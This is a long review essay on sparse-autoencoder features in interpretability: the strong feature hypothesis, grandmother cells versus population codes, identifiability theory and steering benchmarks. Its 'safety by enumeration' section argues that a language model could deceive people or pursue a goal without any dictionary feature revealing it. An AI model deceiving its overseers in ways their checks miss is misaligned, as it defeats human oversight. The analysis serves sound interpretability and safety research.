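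Even a feature with a single, exact job might look meaningless to the people who try to name it. Smith's example is the counter in a computer program that repeats a step. If the program doubles a number four times, the counter goes from 1 to 4, tracking how many doublings the program has done but not the number it started with. If a language model had a feature like this, the passages that activated it might be about cooking, tax law and football. A rater looking for a common subject would find none and give the feature a low score. Smith does not claim that anyone has found such a counter, but he argues that nobody can rule it out without showing that a single pass through a language model is limited to shallow computations. He has heard of features for the *n*th item in a list, but these track something in the text, so a rater could recognise them.

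Smith also noticed a mismatch while studying how the small Pythia language models handle relative clauses. In "the keys that the man has are old", for example, the verb has to agree with "keys", not "man". SAEs helped, and several features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But in the passages from the whole data set that activated these features most strongly, many seemed to have a narrower role. Labels based on those passages would have missed what the features did in the relative clauses. Smith concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which may differ between contexts. His observation is informal and includes no numbers, so it shows that the mismatch can happen but not how often.

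Even when the label "Arabic feature" is correct, it leaves out most of the explanation of how a network recognises Arabic. The feature might respond just to the letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also depend on grammar, which would be much harder to explain. In a later review of his own essay, Smith asked: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, how does the feature understand the concept? He now thinks this regress was probably always fatal to any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity. That seems too strong. A researcher can treat the Arabic feature as one step in a computation and trace what activates it and what it affects, without supposing that the feature understands anything. The regress is a problem for people who think that finding the feature completes the explanation.

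### Safety by enumeration

The strong feature hypothesis matters in practice because one plan for making AI safe relies on it. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Tests on examples cannot establish this, because the model might behave differently in untested situations. If researchers could list every feature, they could make claims about all of the model's computations, including ones that lead to problems nobody had thought of. Olah (2023) repeated in *Interpretability Dreams* that a complete set of features would give researchers something to enumerate over. Smith calls this approach "enumerative safety".

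Elhage and colleagues expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too, since it has to make sense of text about liars. So rather than just check that no feature for deception exists, they hoped to show that such features play no part in particular circuits, which are groups of connected components that carry out a computation. Even this requires a complete list of features that people can interpret correctly.

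Smith doubts that larger dictionaries lead to such a list. He cites a point by Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, that an SAE with unlimited features could learn one for every data point. It would then rebuild every activation vector without showing how the network works. Well before that, an SAE might start to memorise combinations, such as a separate feature for each coloured shape. Smith compares this to Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character who has a perfect memory but cannot form abstractions. Funes gives every number its own name, such as "Olimar" or "the Whale", but the names do not show which number is larger or how to add two of them. A catalogue of features could likewise be precise but useless, especially if it leaves out how the network uses them.

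This objection is fair to a bare catalogue of features but less fair to Olah, who had already written that there might be too many features to understand one at a time. He hoped that they would form families. For example, some language models have neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language, so two variables, token and language, describe a large group of neurons. This doesn't show that most features belong to such families, and Olah's best examples came from vision networks.

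### Tacit representation

Another of Smith's arguments goes further than the case against grandmother cells. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*, which attacks the slogan "no computation without representation". A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. A feature that stands for a concept would be an explicit representation, and so would a pattern of activity across many neurons. Someone can therefore reject localist codes in favor of population codes and still assume that all representation is explicit. Dennett argued that some representation is *tacit*, meaning that the system behaves as if it had the knowledge, but no part of it stands for what it knows.

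Chess shows why some knowledge has to be tacit. A player choosing a move probably has some inner representation of the board, but still has to choose a move on that inner board, which is nearly the same problem. At some point the explanation has to reach a process that just does the right thing. A network could look up an explicit rule for how knights move, or it could have a collection of circuits and rules of thumb that produce legal knight moves, with no feature for the rule.

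Smith applies this to AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a very high level. AlphaZero has a neural network that estimates how good a position is, and researchers can read some facts about a position's strength from that network. But much of AlphaZero's playing ability comes from searching through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a very long search gave better results after A. In one sense AlphaZero "knows" that A is better, but there may be no place inside it that represents the reasons. It does represent the decision, since something has to record which move it chose.

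The same could apply to goals. Many organisms behave as if they were trying to pass on their genes, because their many separate behaviours together have that effect. Nothing inside a bacterium needs to represent the goal. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, researchers could read every entry in a complete dictionary of its features and not find the goal.

The AlphaZero example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but it is weak evidence about language models. AlphaZero's search is a conventional program that repeatedly calls the neural network, so the reasons are missing from the system as a whole, not from a single pass through the network. Smith admits he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The chess rules are a better comparison because they concern what a network can do by itself, but Smith only raises the possibility and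 gives no measurements.

This is enough to undermine a guarantee. If researchers find a feature for deception and show that it affects what the model does, they have learned something whether or not the strong hypothesis is true. They learn much less from searching the whole dictionary and finding nothing suspicious, because the model might deceive people without a feature for deception. Smith himself distinguishes between looking for examples of worrying behaviour and looking for exhaustive guarantees. He thinks that SAEs may be a perfectly good tool for finding examples, that his arguments do not invalidate existing work, and that the search for features is not hopeless.

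His own comparisons are with philosophy and older AI research. In a footnote he likens the strong feature hypothesis to the logical atomism of Bertrand Russell and the early Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which propositions picture facts, and to the idea that people think in an inner language of logical sentences. He also compares it to early AI programs, which relied on handwritten rules. He doesn't think those programs failed because they had fewer than 34 million rules, the number of features in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained.

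### The warning from neuroscience

Hu and colleagues make the historical comparison that Smith leaves out. In their account, neuroscientists found neurons that responded to faces or to bars at a certain angle, and at first proposed that the brain represents objects with gnostic cells and face cells. Research on population codes then shifted attention to what many cells represent together, and later research to how their activity changes over time. Progress came from splitting "how does the brain recognise objects?" into narrower questions, such as how the brain organises information about an object and how other areas read it.

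Experiments that interfered with the brain did not settle these questions. Researchers damaged, silenced or stimulated parts of the brain and established that face-selective neurons contribute to face perception. This is better causal evidence than anyone has for neurons that respond to one person, but it concerns faces in general and left open what the neurons compute. Hu and colleagues give another example from zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silenced a region involved in song, they disrupted the birds' singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recovered. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits further along, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself did. Experiments that force an SAE feature far above its normal range could mislead researchers in a similar way.

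Research on vision networks followed much the same course. Researchers found individual units that responded to objects and other nameable concepts. They later found that this selectivity depended on the axes they examined and poorly predicted a unit's importance for the task. Some interpretable units did matter, since changing them changed what the network did. Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should not automatically treat whatever an interpretability method reveals as a mechanism. The selective units were real, as face cells were, but it was a mistake to treat face cells as a complete explanation.

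The historical part of the paper does not mention SAEs. Elsewhere, Hu and colleagues write that SAEs can find features that are easier to interpret than neurons, but that these features are not the only way to break down a network's activity. They therefore call the features "underdetermined" as mechanisms, meaning that the evidence does not establish one set of them as the right one. They add that individual features may change from one training run to another, while the larger spaces that groups of features occupy stay much the same. They rely on other groups' experiments for both points. They also speak well of research that traces computations through SAE features, and they advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Their general warning would apply to anyone who takes a feature for a mechanism without further evidence, but they do not accuse SAE researchers of this.

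### Whether anyone holds the strong view

Smith is not sure that any particular researcher would defend the strong feature hypothesis if someone spelled it out, but he argues that common methods and plans make sense only if it is true. Raters who score features by the passages that activate them most strongly assume that each feature has a meaning they can understand in isolation. Researchers who plan to enumerate features assume this too, and also that the list can be complete. Smith still thinks that some people hold the view, and points to an illustration in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that he cannot read any other way.

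The Anthropic texts he cites are more cautious than the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues considered one working definition in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. This definition assumes a fixed inventory, but they wrote that they were not "overly attached" to it and thought it important not to settle on a definition too early. They expected linear representations to be widespread, a weaker claim than that they are universal, and found it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. Olah called safety by enumeration "a vague, highly speculative idea" and said the research direction had a significant chance of failing.

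An argument that Olah made in July 2024, in the same Anthropic update, relies more heavily on the strong hypothesis. An SAE with about 13 million features in use had found features for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places. Olah concluded that the model probably has at least 100 times as many features as the SAE had found. This follows only if the model needs a separate feature for each place it can answer questions about. Smith replies that the model might hold some of this knowledge tacitly. It might also combine more general features, as the brain in Bowers's account combines local representations to represent grandmother crying.

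Olah added that it may never be possible to find the rarest features, and Templeton and colleagues admitted that their set was incomplete. Neither caveat counts against the strong hypothesis, because calling a set incomplete assumes that a complete set exists. The July update contains other caveats that do count against it. Olah wrote there that a feature need not be a single direction, and that he was not at all confident that his definitions would last. Elsewhere in the update, three of his colleagues reported some evidence that several features represent a broad topic together, which makes it riskier to interpret one feature by itself.

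The Anthropic researchers therefore did not claim to have shown the strong hypothesis, but they sometimes reasoned as if it were true. The wider field had similar ambitions. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes the field's aim to "completely specify a neural network's computation", possibly in a form as explicit as an outline of a computer program. A person can share that aim and reject the strong hypothesis, because a complete specification need not be a list of monosemantic features.

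In his later review, Smith wrote that *The strong feature hypothesis is wrong* would have been a better title. He remembers the hypothesis, which he also calls "SAE realism", as extremely widespread and influential when he wrote the essay, and thinks it has become much less so. He says people still find SAEs valuable as approximations for exploring and debugging models, but not as a way to find the model's true variables, and he leaves open whether SAEs are worth developing. He also says people very rarely stated the view outright, so it is hard to check how many held it or have given it up.

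## The reply that a direction is already a population code

One reply to the charge is that sparse-autoencoder features are directions, not neurons. A grandmother cell is a single unit, but a network that represents a concept as a direction uses the joint activity of many units, as a population code does.

Hinton (1986) described a distributed representation as one in which each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps to represent many things. The Arabic-script feature fits this description, because its direction draws on many neurons, and the neuron whose activity most closely follows the feature's also responds to other languages.

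Many features are also active at once, on average up to 300 per token in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even if each feature has only one meaning, the network represents the token with a combination of them, much as several of Barlow's cardinal cells together represent a scene.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested whether people find directions easier to interpret than neurons. They associate the grandmother-cell theory with single neurons and present directions as the distributed alternative. For each of 80 neurons from ResNet50, an image classifier, they collected the 300 images that most activated that neuron, broke the network's activity on those images down into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a direction and nine that activated it least,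 then chose which of two new images belonged with the strong ones. Across three experiments with 560 participants in total, people did significantly better with directions, especially in the deepest layers. Removing a direction also changed the network's output more than removing a neuron.

The researchers used an older method than SAEs to find the directions, but their result supports the general idea that directions are better units than neurons. It does not show that the code is free of localist assumptions, because a direction scores well on the task if it has one recognisable theme, which is also what a localist expects of a unit.

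### Why sparse coding is not grandmother-cell coding

Some of the confusion comes from the word "sparse". *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) says that people often call the sparse coding hypothesis the "Grandmother Cell" theory, and contrasts it with distributed coding. But sparseness is about how many units are active at once, while the grandmother-cell theory is about what each unit stands for.

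Sparseness and localism are different properties of a code, and neither implies the other. Suppose a system has 100 units and represents each of 10,000 people by a random set of five. Only 5% of the units are active for any one person, so the code is sparse, but each unit is active for about 500 people and can't identify anyone by itself. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions is localist because each answer has its own meaning, even if half of the answers are "yes" and the code is therefore not sparse.

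The history of SAEs also has little to do with cells for whole objects. Barez and colleagues trace it to the idea that the brain represents what it senses with a few basic signals at a time, which Barlow proposed in 1961 and David Field developed in 1994. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and Field broke natural images down in this way into small, stripe-like patterns, each of which can appear in pictures of almost anything. They found that these patterns resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Chiaburu and colleagues describe the same work in the paragraph after the one about grandmother cells.

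Around the same time, engineers were developing ways to write a signal as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These methods usually solved a new optimisation problem for every signal, which takes too long for the billions of activation vectors a language model produces. An SAE avoids this by training an encoder to compute which entries to use, and how much of each, in one step.

### Four ways to represent coloured shapes

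"Distributed" is also ambiguous. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to illustrate four codes that range from local to highly distributed. Olah (2023) revisits them in *Distributed Representations* and argues that they differ in two ways rather than one.

Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, which makes 16 coloured shapes, and every unit is either on or off.

| Code | What one unit responds to | Units needed | Units on for one object |
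|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One coloured shape, such as a green square | 16 | 1 |
| Semi-local | One colour or one shape | 8 | 2 |
| Semi-distributed | Several colours or several shapes | 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Highly distributed | An arbitrary mixture of coloured shapes | 4 | 0 to 4 |

In Olah's example of a semi-distributed code, units A and B together mean green, and units D and E together mean square. One way to complete the example gives the count of six units. A and C could mean red, B and C blue, and all three yellow, with D, E and F coding the four shapes in the same way. The highly distributed code needs four units because four on-off units have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns, one for each coloured shape.

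The local code is very flexible, though it looks wasteful. With it, a later unit that adds up weighted inputs could respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. The unit could not do this with the semi-local code, because each pair of shapes uses the weights for black, white, circle and triangle once each. The two pairs therefore give the same total input, so the first pair cannot both be above the threshold while the second pair are both below it.

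A researcher could also find "red" in the local code by adding up the units for all the red shapes. But Olah thinks this code shouldn't be understood as having a red feature, because its units stand for whole coloured shapes. Similarly, a direction in a language model can track a concept without being one of the parts from which the network builds its representation.

The semi-local code represents a green square by combining a feature for green with a feature for square. Olah calls this *composition*. Anything the network learns about green can then apply to green shapes it has never seen. The highly distributed code instead relies on superposition, giving each coloured shape its own pattern across shared units. It can store far more unrelated things than it has units, but a later unit usually cannot pick out all the green shapes with a weighted sum. It also has no natural way to represent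 something in between, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

Composition and superposition compete because a layer has a limited number of patterns. Ten on-off units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. If any combination of features can occur, n features need 2ⁿ patterns, so ten units can store only ten features. If only one feature can occur at a time, the units can store up to 1,024. If at most two can occur together, the limit is 44 features, which have 991 possible combinations, while 45 would have 1,036. These limits come from counting patterns alone, and a simple readout may recover fewer features.

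A network can therefore mix the two strategies if its features are sparse. The semi-distributed code, for example, combines colours with shapes, but the colours can share units because an object has only one colour. Olah thinks it is more natural to describe this code by its directions, such as A + B for green, than by its units.

People usually picture an SAE this way too. The activation vector h is like the semi-distributed code, and the list of features z is like the semi-local one. If this picture is right, the SAE does not need a unit for every whole object, so it avoids one of the five localist claims. Experiments must determine whether trained SAEs learn such parts or whole combinations.

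### When the directions are real variables

A stronger version of the reply is that the directions can correspond to real variables in the data, so researchers are right to look for them. It rests on the theory of *identifiability*, the property that the data and the training goal allow only one answer, apart from harmless differences such as the order in which the variables are listed.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that networks represent such variables additively. They added an image model's activation vector for an elephant to its vector for a pink ball, and the sum was close to the vector for a picture of both. In ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant for the model's activations but not for the pixels. The test was small and used simple pictures, but the raw images do not combine in this way, so the network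 must have rearranged the information.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove when a network should do this. Let s be the list of true variables behind an input, such as how much elephant and how much pink a picture contains. The network turns the input into an activation vector h, then computes a weighted sum of h for each possible label and converts the sums into probabilities. Zhou and Klindt assume the true label probabilities come from weighted sums of s in the same way.

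If training succeeds perfectly, the network's probabilities match the true ones. For any two labels, the difference between the network's two sums must then equal the difference between the two true sums. With enough units, this forces the part of h that affects the prediction to have the form

h = As

where A is a fixed table of weights. Every unit is then a weighted mixture of the true variables, however complicated the calculation that produced it. "Enough" means at least n′ units, where n′ is the number of independent weighted sums of the variables that affect the labels. It can be much smaller than the number of variables. If 1,000 variables affect the labels through only 100 weighted sums, n′ is 100.

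The result so far allows every neuron to be a mixture of variables. To get one variable per neuron, Zhou and Klindt add several conditions. The number of units must equal the number of variables, and neither the variables nor the activations can be negative. The variables must usually be small and only occasionally large. The total variation in activity must be fixed, and the network must keep its average squared activity as low as possible.

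An example shows why mixing then takes more energy. Suppose two independent variables each have an average of 1 and a variance of 1. A neuron that copies one of them has an average squared activity of 1 + 1² = 2. A neuron that adds 0.71 of each has the same variance, but its average is about 1.41, so its average squared activity is 1 + 1.41² ≈ 3. Mixing therefore takes 50% more energy for the same variance.

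In simulations, Zhou and Klindt found that neurons lined up with single variables only when both the variables and the activations met these conditions, and even then slowly. They offer this as a possible explanation of grandmother cells, giving the Jennifer Aniston neuron as an example. The theorem explains why a neuron might have one meaning. But a variable in the theorem could just as well be brightness, so it doesn't explain why that meaning would be a whole person.

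If there are more variables than units, the same list of activations could come from many different lists of variables. The *spark* of a set of directions is the smallest number of them that can be multiplied by non-zero numbers and add up to zero. If at most k variables are active at once, the spark of the directions in A must be greater than 2k for each list of activations to have only one sparse explanation. Otherwise, two different lists with at most k active variables each could produce the same activations, and subtracting one list from the other would leave at most 2k directions that add up to zero.

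Consider again the three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

No two of the three directions can cancel, because they lie along different lines, but all three cancel when added in equal amounts, so their spark is 3. If only one variable is active at a time, the spark needs to be greater than 2, which it is. The activation vector (2, 0), for example, can only come from d₁ with a strength of 2. If two variables can be active at once, the spark needs to be greater than 4, which is impossible in a plane. The vector (0.5, 0.87) could then be d₁ + d₂, or d₃ with a strength of −1.

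If strengths cannot be negative, as with SAE features, d₁ + d₂ is the only explanation with at most two active variables. A simple SAE encoder still cannot get every such case right. The row for d₁ would have to give 1 for d₁, for d₁ + d₂ and for d₁ + d₃, so adding d₂ or d₃ would have to make no difference. Only a row of zeros meets that condition, and it cannot distinguish d₁ from d₂. The activation vector can therefore contain information that the SAE cannot recover. Klindt and colleagues cite a general proof that SAEs fall short of the best possible recovery, and report that encoders with more layers do better.

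Klindt and colleagues also estimate roughly how many units are needed to recover K active variables out of N: more than K × log(N/K), multiplied by a constant that they leave out. With 300 active features out of 34 million, the formula gives about 3,500 before applying the constant. These are counts of SAE features in Sonnet, not of true variables, so the estimate shows only that thousands of units could in principle hold millions of sparse variables.

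These guarantees also assume that the table A is known, whereas an SAE has to learn the directions from examples. Zhou and Klindt tested both cases on artificial data that met their conditions. A method trained with the true variables recovered them almost perfectly. A method that had to learn the directions without seeing the variables, which is closer to what an SAE does, reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with them when one variable was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active. Without further assumptions, no method of this kind can reliably separate features that always occur together, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

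If a layer has fewer than n′ units, it can't carry all the weighted sums that affect the labels. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoder is then generally nonlinear, so h is no longer a fixed mixture of the variables. In their simulations with n′ = 8, more flexible encoders did better than linear ones with 2, 4 or 6 units, and both kinds were nearly perfect with 8 or 10. The proof assumes that all the variables can vary at once, which strictly sparse variables never do, so it doesn't show what happens to them in a layer that is too small.

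### What the theory assumes

Most of the theory's assumptions are untested for language models.

| Assumption | Which results need it | Status for language models |
|---|---|---|
| A list of true variables generates the data, and each input determines their values | All | Untested, and perhaps untestable |
| The true probabilities depend on weighted sums of the variables | All | Untested |
| The network makes its predictions from weighted sums of h | All | Roughly true of the last layer by design, but not of earlier layers |
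| Training finds the best possible solution | All | Untested |
| The layer has at least n′ units | Linear mixing and sparse recovery | Unknown, because n′ is unknown |
| At most k variables are active, and the spark is greater than 2k | Sparse recovery | Untested |
| There are as many units as variables, nothing is negative, and activity is costly | One variable per neuron | Incompatible with superposition, which needs more variables than units |

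The third assumption matters because researchers often train SAEs on activations from the middle of a model, as Templeton and colleagues did. The theorems do not cover that case, because further nonlinear layers stand between h and the prediction.

The first assumption matters most for the charge because it is the claim of a fixed inventory. The theorems assume that the list of variables already exists, so they cannot be used to answer Plaut and McClelland's question about toast. Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap in their account is whether there is a true sparse process behind the data, and that this may be a philosophical question that neither data nor theory will settle.

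Zhou and Klindt did look for indirect evidence in real systems. If neurons in two networks have captured the same true variable, each should have a close match in the other network. They therefore predicted that neurons that are easier to interpret would have better matches. This was true for all 12 comparisons between four vision models. The pattern was weaker in three small language models, which they tested on single words. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant.

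These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Two networks might share easily interpreted neurons because certain patterns are common in their training data, whether or not those patterns belong to a fixed list of variables. The comparisons were also between individual neurons, so they do not test whether SAEs recover variables from superposition.

Zhou and Klindt show that, under stated conditions, researchers can recover separate variables from a code in which every neuron is a mixture. A critic who claims that they could never do so has to argue that the conditions fail.

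### Where the reply falls short

A pattern over many units is not always a population code in an interesting sense. Suppose a localist code represents grandmother as (1, 0) and the neighbour as (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both units now take part in representing both people, so the code fits Hinton's description. But the rotation preserves the distance and the angle between the two patterns, and a later unit can still compute any weighted sum that it could compute from the old code.

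Olah calls this a trivial kind of distributed representation and sets it aside because it does not change the geometry. Elhage and colleagues make the related point that, in a network that turns words into vectors, someone could scramble the units with a random linear transformation and reverse it in the weights that follow without changing the network's behavior. Whether a single unit has a meaning then depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

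Superposition is more than a rotation, because no rotation can give each of three directions in a plane its own unit when there are only two. The overlap between the directions is a real property of the code, so the reply succeeds against the claim that SAE researchers are still looking for grandmother neurons. It also shows that a network can spread every concept over many neurons and still have meaningful directions.

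But a code is localist or distributed only relative to a particular set of units. If each feature has one meaning that a person can read without checking the others, the SAE's list z is localist by definition, even if h is a population code.

SAE features could be localist for simple properties and distributed for objects that combine several of them, much as the letter units in the model of reading are localist for letters and distributed for words. That would make them closer to Barlow's cardinal cells than to grandmother cells. But the Golden Gate Bridge feature, if its label is right, stands for a whole object.

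The strongest version of the charge is about z. Anyone who says that SAE features are the network's real variables is claiming that the network simulates something like a larger one with one neuron per concept. The critic doubts that this larger network exists. Pointing out that the real network spreads its concepts over many neurons doesn't address that doubt, because both sides already accept that.

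## The reply that features are useful and revisable coordinates

Defenders of SAEs can also give up the claim that the features are the network's real variables. They can instead treat a dictionary as a coordinate system that researchers choose for describing a population code. Researchers keep it while it helps them predict or change what the network does, and replace it when another works better. Plaut and McClelland's question about which kinds of toast get a unit is then easy to answer, because a kind gets one if it is worth distinguishing for the task at hand.

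Barez and colleagues list "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability among six orientations in the field. Pragmatic researchers judge a method by how well it performs on safety-related tasks, while ambitious researchers want a complete account of how a network works. The coordinate view suits pragmatic researchers, though an ambitious researcher could also hold it and look for that account in something other than features.

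### What a choice of coordinates leaves free

Suppose two units have activities 3 and 1. A researcher could instead record their sum, 4, and their difference, 2, since either pair of numbers determines the other. Suppose a later unit adds twice the first activity to the second, which gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. In the new coordinates, the same unit adds 1.5 times the sum to 0.5 times the difference, which gives 6 + 1 = 7. The researcher's choice of coordinates doesn't change the later unit's activity.

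Switching to sums and differences loses no information, whereas an SAE fails to rebuild part of the activation vector. In that respect a dictionary is more like a flat map of the globe, which always distorts something. The Mercator projection preserves angles, so a sailor can draw a constant compass course as a straight line. But it makes Greenland look about as large as Africa, which is about 14 times as large. Other projections preserve areas but distort shapes. The best projection depends on the map's purpose, but a map that put Greenland south of Africa would be wrong for any purpose.

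With an SAE, researchers choose the size of the dictionary, how sparse the features should be, and what to call them. They then observe how much of the activation vector the dictionary rebuilds, which passages activate a feature, and what the model writes when they artificially increase that feature's activation. Confusing the choices with the observations can lead to mistakes, such as saying that Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million concepts because its largest dictionary had 34 million features, a number the researchers chose.

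### Different versions of the view

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) came to the pragmatic view through a negative result in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further, and their experiments led them to doubt that larger dictionaries will produce such a set. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task, but admit they cannot say which size suits which task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist and suggest looking for them with other methods.

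Without a rule for choosing dictionary size, researchers have to use trial and error. If they try eight dictionaries on one test and report the best score, that score is partly due to luck. The score is more reliable if they choose the dictionary using one set of examples and test it on another.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They reject the search for a single correct set of parts, and object to the metaphor of "carving neural networks at their joints" because it suggests that such a set exists. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and can explain why a neuron fires by describing its ion channels without concluding that the channels are more real than the neuron.

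The comparison with biology supports using several levels of description better than it supports using several dictionaries at one level. Accounts of organs and cells are compatible because organs consist of cells, but two dictionaries for the same layer may have no such relation. If two anatomists produced conflicting lists of the organs in one body, their colleagues would assume that at least one list was wrong.

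Hu and colleagues ask for more than usefulness. They say researchers should treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis, by stating precisely what they want to explain and then testing the proposed unit against neighbouring levels. If one unit seems responsible for a behaviour, researchers can check whether the rest of the population still carries out the computation without it, and if a pattern across the population seems responsible, they can check whether a few neurons would be enough. Once they know how the parts interact, they should ask again whether they started with the right unit. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which an algorithm inside language models stayed much the same across training and model size, while the components that carried it out changed. In such cases, an explanation in terms of the algorithm would generalise better than one in terms of the components.

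Unlike a hypothesis, a choice of coordinates can't be false, only inconvenient. Someone who says "this feature is a handy label for Arabic text" therefore claims much less, and needs less evidence, than someone who says "the model uses this feature to predict Arabic text".

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are especially good for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones. A known concept is one the researcher names at the start of the task, as in "does this text mention dogs?" or "make the model flatter the user less". To answer "what makes people click on a headline?", the researcher has to find the concept. Even a familiar answer such as surprise counts as unknown, because the researcher could not have named it beforehand.

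### Acting on known concepts

Peng and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each question, they trained one classifier on activation vectors from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and another on the SAE features for the same text. The classifier trained on features did no better, including when examples were few, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some of the training labels were wrong.

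Peng and colleagues note that the SAE's version of a token contains less information than the original activation vector. This explains why features would not win with unlimited examples, but not why they failed to win with few. If a dictionary has a feature for the concept, the classifier only has to find that one feature, which should take fewer examples than learning a whole direction. But the dictionary may have had no such feature for many of the 113 questions.

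Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and *steering*, or changing a model's activity so that it writes about a chosen concept. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for each of two layers in each of two Gemma models. For detection, a language model wrote texts that contained each concept and misleading texts that used a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

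To test steering, the researchers pushed the Gemma models towards a concept while the models answered ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating reduces it sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

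| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: retraining the model with a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: learning one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means: average vector with the concept minus average vector without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
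| SAE feature that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe: learning the direction that best separates the two kinds of text | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Methods that take much less compute beat SAE features on both tasks. The difference in means needs only 144 example texts per concept and simple arithmetic. But ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, also uses one direction per concept, and it steered more than three times as well as the SAE features. The results are therefore evidence against the directions and labels that came with these SAEs, but not against directions in general.

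The labels were a large part of the problem in detection. Each concept in the test was the published label of a feature, so that feature should have detected it well, but it scored only 0.695. When the researchers used the training examples to choose a feature instead, the score rose to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a better feature for the concept than the one labeled with it. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automated labels, which tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract themes. But counting words, which requires no access to the model, scored almost as well, at 0.914.

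The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but almost the worst for steering, and choosing SAE features that were better at detection did not improve steering. This fits the advice to choose coordinates by task, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes one list of features will serve every purpose.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*, using a different method to label features. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activated each feature predicted each tag. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. Then they steered Gemma 2 9B with these features and scored the answers as AxBench does.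 On several forums, the features did about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the labels. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, possibly because the tags are simpler concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen found that their selected features steered better than random ones even under the old labels, so part of the gain came from picking better features. Steering strength probably does not explain the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen write that they chose a strength for each feature while AxBench used one for all, but Wu and colleagues say that AxBench also chose it separately for each concept. Since Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not how well the typical feature does.

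Jørgensen and Hansen think that the comparison with prompting may be unfair, because developers train models to follow instructions. They call steering with features a form of "controlled damage" that is not much use in products but can confirm what a feature means. Their method first computes the part of the activation vector h that the SAE fails to rebuild. It then changes the activation of one feature from z_i to a chosen value α, decodes the new list, and adds the missing part back. Everything except the changed feature cancels out, which leaves

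h + (α − z_i) d_i

where d_i is the feature's direction. If z_i is 2 and α is 10, for example, the method just adds eight times the direction to the original vector. A successful test therefore says something about that direction and its label, but nothing about whether the rest of the dictionary is correct or complete.

According to Peng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of SAE research in response to the negative results of 2025. Jørgensen and Hansen's rebuttal came later, but it would not have removed the practical reason for the decision, which is that anyone who already knows the concept can still get a better result by asking for it in words.

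### Discovering unknown concepts

The main evidence for the positive half of Peng and colleagues' claim comes from an earlier study led by Movva, who also co-wrote the position paper. Movva and colleagues studied texts paired with outcomes, such as news headlines and how much engagement they received. They trained an SAE on vectors that represented whole texts, selected the features that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe what each feature responded to. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more engagement. Peng and colleagues report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, sorting the texts into topics or counting phrases. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

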